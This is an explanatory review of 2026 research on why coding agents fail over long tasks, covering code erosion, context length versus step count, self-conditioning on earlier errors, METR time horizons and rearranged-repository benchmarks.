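Newer models have barely raised the main score. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate at 16.3%, only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 13.3%. This may be partly because the tests check edge cases that the agent has to infer. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, describe pass rates on the benchmark as nearly saturated when measured by the share of individual tests passed, so the agents' programs apparently meet most of the tests' requirements but seldom all of them.

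The leaderboard also has two results for Opus 5.5 in the same version of Claude Code. With more reasoning effort, its erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and its verbosity from 0.35 to 0.24, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.3% to 12.8%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of runs, but it gives no sign that cleaner code helped the model pass later checkpoints.

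### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. One listed habits to avoid, including huge functions, deep nesting and long chains of conditions. The other asked the agent to plan before coding and to improve the code afterwards. Agents given either prompt wrote cleaner programs from the start. With the list of habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21.

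But quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, so the instructions reduced the initial problems without slowing the decline. GPT-5.4's code, however, improved over the checkpoints when it had the list of habits. The prompts also raised costs by an average of 12.1%, and GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with the list, compared with 14.8% without it.

This was a weak test of whether an agent can keep its code in order when asked. From the second checkpoint on, the prompt with the list also included the line "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." That line discourages the agent from reorganising old code, even though code_search needs this at its third checkpoint.

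*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents repeatedly asked to refactor code (to reorganise it without changing what it does) mostly made ordinary edits. Recognised restructuring operations, such as moving or extracting a function, made up only 7.2% to 20.6% of the changes, depending on the model. The agents also added more code than they removed, and sometimes undid their own earlier work.

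### More requirements, not more time

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, studied another way in which structure causes trouble. Their agents built the server for a blogging site, always with the same 19 operations, and 291 automatic checks tested its behaviour. The researchers varied how much of the internal design they prescribed. At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a given web framework, such as Flask or Django. Higher levels added up to three further requirements:

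- a layered architecture, in which code for web requests, business rules and data access sits in separate folders and depends on the others in one direction only
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular object-relational mapper, a library that converts between database tables and objects in the program

Across eight frameworks, these combinations made 80 new-build tasks. Dente and colleagues tested seven models, each in one or both of two harnesses. Eight pairings of model and harness passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level, and their average pass rate was 30 percentage points lower at the highest level. Qwen3-Coder-Next in mini-swe-agent fell from 86.4% to 46.1%, while MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands fell only from 95.6% to 78.6%.

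The experiment compared separate runs in which agents received fewer or more requirements, all in the first prompt. It therefore provides no evidence about whether an agent becomes less likely to follow a rule as a session goes on, although the word "decay" suggests this and popular accounts often describe the result as agents drifting away from their instructions.

The agents also rarely broke the structural rules. A run that broke one scored zero, but without this penalty the average drop would still have been 28 points instead of 30. The agents lost most of their points because the finished server misbehaved. In the failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next, the largest group of logic errors was database queries that ran but returned the wrong results.

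The kind of requirement also mattered, not just the number. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average and requiring SQLite by 14.3, compared with 9.1 for the layered architecture and less than 2 for the object-relational mapper. GPT-5.2 did better at the highest level (48.0%) than at the one below it (27.1%). An agent with no required database can probably keep the site's data in memory, so requiring a database gives it more to build as well as more to remember.

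Dente and colleagues added 20 tasks that used existing implementations of the same site, with layers, PostgreSQL and a mapper already in place. In each task, they removed a feature and asked the agent to restore it. GPT-5.2 running in OpenHands did best, succeeding in 55% of tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 13% to 17%. Agents therefore also struggle when they have to infer the conventions from existing code. But there is no version of these tasks in loosely structured code, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the structure. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

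### Does eroded code cause later failures?

Agents in SlopCodeBench were hardly more likely to fail after a checkpoint with high erosion, although they should be if erosion makes a program harder to extend. The correlation between a program's erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

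These correlations can't settle the question, because each agent worked on each checkpoint only from its own earlier code. A fair test needs the same request on two different starting versions of the code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison in October 2026. They drew 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

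The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. They were further behind when they also had to pass all the earlier tests:

| Later changes | Number | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

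Success here means passing the new tests and all earlier ones, so an agent that inherits a fault has to repair it. That accounts for much of the gap in the second row, but not all, since the agents' success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower on these changes. Where their own code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code. After removing cases where the agent had already solved the next task by accident, and a few that could not run, Pan and colleagues put the difference at 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This agrees with Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of human and agent code.

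One of the failures involved unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. An agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as a single piece of text. Its function split the text into lines but dropped the line endings, which the hidden tests required. When the agent was next asked to let another part of the library accept text, it copied its faulty method. When the same agent started from the developers' code instead, it used their method and passed. The agent's code was short and easy to read, so cleaner structure would not have prevented this failure.

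An agent's code can pass its tests and still break code that is added later. In a library for scheduling tasks, an agent had to make old code work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for this request and the next one. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' replacement, so it crashed in 8 of 10 tests when added to the agent's version. A developer adding that code would probably have noticed the missing function at once, so the failure is partly a result of replaying the project's history. Still, the agent made a narrow repair where the project needed a general one, and no test at the time could detect this.

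Pan and colleagues give good evidence that ordinary agent edits, if correct, don't make the next edit harder. They can't say much about programs that agents have written from scratch, because the developers' changes had a median of 17 lines and people had designed nearly all of the surrounding code. The comparison also leaves out the agents' worst work, since the last row of the table includes only code that passed the earlier tests.

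In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) varied the whole program instead of a few recent edits. They compared cleaner and messier versions of six projects, keeping the behaviour the same. Agents created the messier version of three projects by merging helper functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code, and the cleaner version of the other three by tidying messy code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 runs.

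The model passed about the same share of hidden tests in the cleaner versions (91.3%) as in the messier ones (92.1%). In the cleaner versions, it used 7% fewer input tokens and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign that the agent is unsure about an earlier edit. These returns fell by 51% in tasks that spanned several modules and by 20% in tasks centred on one complicated function or class.

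Cleaner code did not always reduce the number of input tokens an agent used. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could then search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the important code but left that code as it was, and the agent used 8% more. Overall, the cleaner version needed fewer input tokens in only 16 of the 27 tasks where the two versions differed. Token use also varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, and the highest run typically used about two and a half times as many tokens as the lowest.

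This design isolates cleanliness well, but it covers only one request at a time. More than 90% of tests passed in both versions, so clean code had little room to improve the pass rate. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't check whether the agent had broken the project's existing tests, so the unchanged pass rate is no evidence about regressions. They work for SonarSource, which makes the analysis tool that defined "clean" in the study, although the result for correctness does little to promote that tool.

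### Removing the erosion

Chapados and colleagues tested the effect of erosion over many checkpoints by removing it. They ran 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. After each turn in which the agent changed code, the harness listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general advice at the same points, but no measurements.

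GPT-6 Luna's programs ended with an average erosion of 0.70 in the control group and below 0.01 when the agent received the measurements. Erosion also nearly disappeared in the other models' programs, and the average stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Specific and frequent feedback can therefore prevent the decline that Orlanski and colleagues observed, at least by their own measure.

The programs did not become more correct. When the feedback also listed lines that the agent's own tests had missed, the share of hidden tests passed at the last checkpoint changed by −1.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.1). Other analyses of the same data suggest a small loss. Removing almost all measurable erosion therefore brought no detectable benefit over three to eight checkpoints. This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that erosion causes agents' later failures.

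This is weaker evidence that the programs themselves became simpler, because the agents reduced their scores largely by splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Total branching in those models' programs did fall by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

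Some studies do suggest that models work better with healthier code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) asked models to refactor code and checked whether it still worked. Five medium-sized models broke healthy code 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy code. The difference was less clear for Claude Sonnet, and when Claude worked as an agent, it broke only about 5% of the code and made cautious changes throughout. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) reports that models write more effective tests for healthier code. Structure may matter more for weaker models, or for models that must answer in one attempt without running anything.

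Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help in programs of millions of lines. This is plausible, because an agent can make up for poor structure in a small program by reading more of it. At ten tokens a line, the 240-line main function in forge is about 2,400 tokens, so an agent can easily read all of it before each edit. In a program that fills many context windows, the agent has to choose what to read, and duplicated logic or misleading names could make it miss the code it needs. The existing experiments are too small to test this.

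## Experiments that separate long inputs from long runs

A larger program gives an agent more to read and usually more to do. In an ordinary session, the input also grows with the number of steps, because the harness adds the result of every step to the history. If an agent starts making mistakes after 200 steps, the prompt may have become too long for the model to use well, or the agent may have had more chances to make a mistake.

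Suppose the shop agent reads 300 pages of billing code and then changes one line. The input is long but the run is short, so giving the model less text might help. Now suppose the agent renames a field in 200 small files, and the harness clears the history after each one. Every prompt is short, but if the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each file, it has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. Shortening the prompts wouldn't improve those odds, but checking each file after the change might.

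### When longer inputs lower accuracy

In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that language models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle" after the paper's title. In 2025, Hong and colleagues measured context rot, the more general decline in performance as prompts get longer.

Du and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models do worse on long prompts only because they can't find the passage they need. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the model retrieves the needed text perfectly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that accuracy fell even when the extra length was blank space, or tokens masked so that the model couldn't attend to them.

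The distance between the passage and the question may explain these results, since models have had less training on connecting text across such gaps. Misleading text can't be the whole explanation, because blank space contains nothing misleading, and neither can competition for attention, because masked tokens receive none. In a real session, several mechanisms probably operate at once, because the extra text consists of logs and old code that can mislead the model and compete for its attention.

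Du and colleagues proposed that the model first retrieve the relevant text and then solve the problem. The shop agent, for example, would copy out the comment that all amounts are in cents just before editing the function. This takes little effort, but they did not compare it with writing out an irrelevant block of the same length, so the benefit may not come from the copied content.

### How much of this affects coding agents

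The largest drop for code is a second-hand figure from *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which cites a strong model whose score on long software tasks fell from 29% to 3% as its context grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The larger context also contains many more files that the model could confuse with the right one, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone. *The Spec Growth Engine* also mentions a rule of thumb among practitioners to become cautious once the window is about 40% full, which would be 400,000 tokens in a million-token window. The exact point depends on the model and the task, and nobody has proven a threshold.

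*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) shows how easily missing information can be mistaken for an effect of length. Agents received the same five facts in a description of either 38 or 664 words, and the longer version did no harm, even to smaller models. On a harder version of the task, agents always succeeded with the short description and never with the long one, but the long one left out information they needed. Once that information was added, the long description worked as well as the short one on every model tried. A 664-word text is tiny compared with a coding session, so this experiment can't rule out harm at 100,000 tokens.

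Zheng and colleagues worked with histories of a more realistic size. In an ordinary harness, a snapshot of every file the agent reads stays in the history, even after the agent edits the file. On the PolyBench tasks, 834 of Claude Sonnet 4's 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files it had already read, and each added another full copy. CORVUS instead keeps a list of the files the agent has asked for and adds their current contents to the end of the prompt before every step, so the prompt never contains duplicate or outdated copies of a file.

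They compared this with an otherwise identical agent on 573 tasks from PolyBench and SWE-bench Pro, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 and a large Qwen3-Coder model. The final prompts were 15% to 32% shorter, and the agents needed up to 37% fewer steps, but they solved about the same share of tasks. If the redundant text had been causing many of the failures, removing it should have raised the solve rate. But a cut of at most a third may be too small to reveal the effect, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a session ten times as long.

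No public test seems to vary length alone on coding tasks with models from the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence is that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra did better on Cuadron and Gupta's chains in one continuous conversation than in twenty fresh ones. But the projects were too small to confirm or refute Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens.

### The same steps delivered in three ways

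Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, set out to separate the length of the context from the number of steps, using 10,664 runs by nine models. The paper's subtitle refers to production decision-making, but the tasks are small artificial puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly, and none of them involves code:

- Ledger: keep several account balances up to date through a series of operations
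- Refchain: follow one variable through a series of assignments, with distractions in between
- Cipher: apply a series of edits to a short string in the right order
- ToolQA: follow a hidden chain of nodes with an inspection tool, where each node reveals the next

For Ledger, Refchain and Cipher, Mittal presented the same 2 to 32 operations under three conditions and measured how much success declined each time the number of operations doubled.

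| Condition | What the model received | Slope per doubling, in logits | Success at 32 steps if it were 95% at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 77% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a record of the current state and only recent history | −0.69 | 55% |
| Padded | All instructions in a single turn | −0.40 | 79% |

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A slope of −0.69 halves the odds each time the number of steps doubles, so after four doublings, from 2 steps to 32, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, or a 55% success rate. A slope of −0.44 cuts the odds by only about a third per doubling, which leaves a success rate of 77% at 32 steps. The 95% starting rate is illustrative. Padded runs started lower than natural ones, so the last row of the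 table makes them look better than they were.

Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline. The compressed runs had less text to process but declined faster than the natural runs, by a margin far too large to be chance. The padded runs declined at about the same rate as the natural ones.

The results from the compressed condition are a good reason not to cut an agent's history carelessly. They are weaker evidence that length is harmless, because shortening the history also removed information. If the record of the account balances contained a mistake, the model could no longer correct it by rereading the earlier instructions.

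The padded condition doesn't test length either, because despite its name it contains no filler. The model receives the same operations in one message, probably with less text, since there are no replies in between. The result suggests that dividing the work into turns doesn't cause the decline. A fair test of length would fix the number of operations, say at 16, and put increasing amounts of irrelevant log output between them. Mittal's conclusion may still be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

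Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. Mittal reports that success follows a constant error rate per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. At such a rate, 95% success at 2 steps would become 44% at 32, not 77%. The slower decline probably comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, because the easy ones keep the average up after the models start failing the hard ones. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The projections may average separate curves for each model and task, but they don't follow from the formula given.

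In Mittal's ToolQA tests, seven of the nine models completed a two-step chain every time, but none completed a 16-step chain in more than a third of its runs. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 runs. The drop was too sudden to be explained by a constant error rate per step. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight steps to 13% at 16, whereas a constant rate would have left it at about 76%. The interface may have caused some of the failures, because in 21% of all runs the model at some point produced output that the program could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

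The models are also old, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed nearly all single requests, some of which took well over sixteen model calls, so a collapse within sixteen steps doesn't describe current models doing ordinary coding work.

### Dependent steps

*ProgramDistill* (2026) provides evidence closer to coding. Its tasks, built from interactive web applications, require the agent to make a series of interdependent repairs, and the scores of nine models fell as the number of repairs rose. Tasks with more repairs generally had longer prompts, so the researchers checked whether length could explain the decline. Most of the growth in average prompt size came by the fourth repair, but scores kept falling after that. Scores also tended to fall with more repairs among runs with similar prompt sizes.

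Prompt size in that study depended on what each agent chose to read, so the study isn't a controlled experiment on length, but it is still fairly good evidence that length is not the whole explanation. It doesn't show that agents get worse at each repair, because a task with eight repairs offers more chances to fail even if the agent's skill stays the same. Kim and colleagues also found no sign that length was the cause when they analyzed spoiled patches.

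On puzzles and algorithmic tasks, *LEAD* (2026) compared truncating the context with breaking the task into small steps that the model handles in isolation. Isolation improved reliability much more than managing context length did. But a model given only one step can't detect an error in an earlier one, so LEAD's own method looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions. This trade-off is harder for coding agents. Starting a fresh conversation for every request is a form of isolation, and it seems to have hurt results in the chains of twenty requests, where the work depended on earlier decisions.

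*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) argues for shortening the context, based on the hypothesis that a model reasons reliably when its context is short and less reliably when it is long. After each stretch of reasoning, the model writes a summary and continues from that alone. Training uses the model's own behaviour with a short context as the standard, so the method needs no outside teacher. A synthetic experiment supported both the hypothesis and the method.

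This conflicts less with Mittal's result than it seems to, because a good summary shortens the text but keeps what matters, while a window of only recent turns drops old information whether or not it matters. Whether shortening helps depends on what is kept, and the main risk when commercial agents compact a session is losing something important.

Length and step count may also interact. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that a model's chance of losing track of its own work rises with every step:

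$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+\gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon(d)$ is the error rate at step $d$, given that all earlier steps were correct, $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate, and $\gamma$ is how quickly attention fades. $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier output well. The paper puts this at hundreds of steps, far below the hundreds of thousands of tokens a context window can hold. On this account, a run could fail long before the window is full.

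A rising error rate makes a large difference over a long run. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If the rate starts at 1% and climbs evenly to 2% by the last step, the chance is 22%. But even if an agent's results closely fit this calculation, they would not show why errors increase. The cause might be the amount of text in the model's input or the mistakes in that text.

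### Models that see their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the correct totals are 12 and then −28.

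A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn count as a failure. In Mittal's study, per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Unless those steps were also scored independently of earlier mistakes, a single early mistake could account for much of that fall.

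Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, telling them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so any differences in accuracy had to come from the errors. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased.

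Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. A wrong sum is a more likely continuation after a long list of wrong sums than after a list of correct ones.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added mistakes to it. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

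Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that these models' training rewards success at a task instead of plausible continuation. The second is that the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Two findings support the second reason. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models that don't think.

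Self-conditioning of this kind may be a smaller problem than the original result suggests, since most coding agents now use thinking models. Tests on newer models are hard to find. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from October 2026, uses the same range of Qwen3 models. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, but it does not separate the two causes as Sinha and colleagues did.

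Cuadron and Gupta's restarts come closest to testing whether recent coding models make more errors when they can see their earlier mistakes. If they do, starting a new conversation after a silent miss should have helped, but it helped none of the three models. The test is rough because the new conversation also removed useful information.

A clean conversation also leaves the faulty code in place. Adding 12 to a running total is the same operation whether or not the total is right, but a coding agent has to build on its earlier edits. If it has wrongly changed the order total to dollars, a refund function that fits the new code will also be wrong, however carefully the agent thinks. Self-conditioning and faulty code could each explain part of the clustering of mistakes that Rahman and colleagues found, and telling them apart requires an experiment that plants errors.

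Writing down the current state may prevent some slips. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models that kept a written counter did not lose count. In another 2026 study, by Pai and Xian, models had to carry a round number through 196 tool calls without writing it out, and they lost track of it. A coding agent could keep a list of the callers it has already updated instead of reconstructing it from a long history.

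Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model more and more words to add up at once and recorded the largest number of words at which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six, while its thinking counterpart R1 handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These are very large differences between models released within a few months of each other. However, a model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order, so this is an easier kind of long run than most programming.

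### What METR's time horizons add

Small reductions in an agent's error rate per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. If the error rate is constant throughout a run, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% extends the run that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents can handle increasingly long tasks.

According to Cotra, the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. The week-long tasks that Faisal reported in November are longer still.

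METR measures a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's success rate against the time people take to complete the same tasks. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, not the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go. A longer horizon can therefore come from needing fewer steps per task as well as from making fewer errors per step. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many actions per task as GPT-5.4, which suggests that both are happening.

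METR's tasks test work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. An agent that quickly lost track of its own work should do badly on such tasks, so rising time horizons are good evidence against any fixed limit of sixteen or a hundred steps.

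The exact numbers are much less certain than the trend. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 took humans eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described the relevant capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

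ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, so a twelve-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published estimates may be too low.

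Equal multiples of human task time don't represent equal AI progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

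Work inside companies may also be much harder for agents than METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation suggested that the best models of early September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam puts this task length at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

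Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The METR side of the comparison is also projected from a separate index of benchmark scores rather than measured, and critics have objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. But the factor of 2.3 in human times is too small to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which is mostly absent from METR's self-contained tasks.

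## Edits that depend on facts in other files

Real work is messy partly because a correct edit in one file often depends on a fact in another, as the shop's order total depends on three callers that count in cents. SWE-bench seldom tests this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *REPOMIRAGE* that when GPT-5 solved a task on SWE-bench Verified, it had opened only one file in 53.8% of cases and at most three in 88.0%. To see how agents perform when they need more of the project, the researchers rearranged the code behind the same tasks.

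### The same program, rearranged

REPOMIRAGE changes where a project keeps its information but not what the program does. It makes three kinds of change around the file that contains the bug:

- It moves constant values into separate data files.
- It replaces direct imports of libraries with chains of four small files, each of which passes the library on to the next.
- It renames the file and puts a folder with the old name in its place, which loads the renamed file. It also adds decoys, which are near-copies that the program never runs.

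Here is what moving a constant would do to an invented function from the shop:

```python
# Before
def can_refund(order):
    return order.age_in_days <= 30

# After (dependency_a7.json contains {"k1": 30})
import json
values = json.load(open("dependency_a7.json"))

def can_refund(order):
    return order.age_in_days <= values["k1"]
```

Both versions accept the same refunds. But anyone who wants to know the refund period now has to open a second file, where the name `k1` gives no clue to what the number means.

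Li and colleagues checked that each project's existing tests still passed after the changes and that the reference patch still fixed the bug. Eight models then attempted the tasks in mini-swe-agent. On average, they solved 66.8% of the original tasks and 49.8% of the rearranged ones, and the number of files they opened per task rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, GPT-5's from 65.0% to 49.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 38.4% to 18.2%.

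The paper's abstract gives a much larger fall, from 66.8% to 25.3%, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. For the lower figure, the researchers replaced most of the bug fixes with puzzles about the rearrangement. The agent had to restore a missing link in an import chain, pick out the real file among the decoys, or work out which name belonged to which value in a data file. The only bug fixes they kept were those whose reference patches change several files. On those, the average success rate still fell from 34.8% to 17.9%.

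Some of these losses may come from agents' memory of the original projects rather than from trouble connecting files. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could name the buggy file in SWE-bench Verified tasks with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the project's structure. In one rearranged Django task, `forms.py` became `flux_cinder_hh.py`, so an agent that remembered the original layout would have found only a wrapper at the old location. Few real projects contain decoys, too. The experiment shows that agents rely on familiar names and nearby values, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary projects cause such errors.

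### More reading and fewer edits

On the rearranged projects, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more files and used a larger share of their steps before making their first edit. After searching or reading, they were more likely to search or read again and less likely to edit. Li and colleagues call this "exploration drift". It is almost the opposite of narrowing focus, because the agents looked at more of the system and still solved fewer tasks. Some of the extra reading was unavoidable, since the answer was now spread across more files.

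Agents then received a one-page description of how the projects had changed. From it they learned, for example, that files beginning with `proxy_` formed import chains and that some files were decoys, but not which file to edit. GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% at repairing import chains and from 36.8% to 61.8% at matching names to values. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on the matching task rose from 57.6% to 85.4%.

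Li and colleagues conclude that agents find the right files but fail to organize what they read into a picture of the structure. The gains fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, which is that the description helped by telling agents that somebody had deliberately rearranged the project, and how. An agent with no reason to expect decoys could waste many steps on them, however well it organized its notes.

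The proposed remedy, RepoAnchor, uses no such inside information. One agent explores the project and writes a summary of the relevant files, their roles and the links between them. A second agent reads the summary and does the task. This raised success for all four models tested, on all four kinds of task. On bugs that span several files, it helped more than the researchers' own description did. But two agents do more work than one, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the summary and how much from the extra exploration.

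### Coherence debt

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, offer a way to describe what an agent is missing when it edits. They treat a task as a set of linked facts, such as the unit of an amount, the name of a function or a rule in a document. Two facts are linked if relying on one or changing it requires the other to stay consistent. The facts that the agent can get neither from its recent context nor from the model's training are the edit's coherence debt:

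$$D(e)=\left|\,C\setminus(R\cup K)\,\right|$$

$C$ is the set of facts that the edit $e$ requires, $R$ is the set in the agent's recent context, and $K$ is the set the model learned in training.

Suppose the shop agent has to write a refund function, which requires four linked facts:

1. The order total is in cents.
2. The payment company expects refunds in cents.
3. Python's `//` operator divides without leaving a fraction.
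4. The accounts module records refunds as negative numbers.

The agent has just read the order-total function and the payment code, so $R$ contains facts 1 and 2. The model knows fact 3 from training. The agent hasn't opened the accounts module, so fact 4 is missing and the debt is 1. The refund function may pass the agent's tests and still add every refund to the shop's income. The debt falls to 0 if the agent opens the accounts module, but returns to 1 if compaction deletes fact 4 before the edit.

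The formula leaves out how much text the agent has read. Reading fifty more files doesn't reduce the debt unless one of them contains fact 4.

### Supplying and withholding facts

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this account with seven models and five harnesses, though not every model took part in every experiment. They invented four programming libraries and asked models to convert code from an old version of each library to a new one, with 12 requirements per task. Without tools or access to the rules, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials. With the rules and source files in the prompt, they met at least nine of the 12 in 299 of 300 trials. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this unsurprising result as a calibration.

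A test with a real library, Pydantic, gives more evidence about memory. Without any files, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 trials. When the researchers changed the library's names but not its behaviour, the models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. Seven models from different companies had apparently been relying on much the same knowledge, and they failed at the same point when it no longer applied. This supports the suspicion that some of the drop on rearranged SWE-bench projects occurs because models can no longer rely on what they remember.

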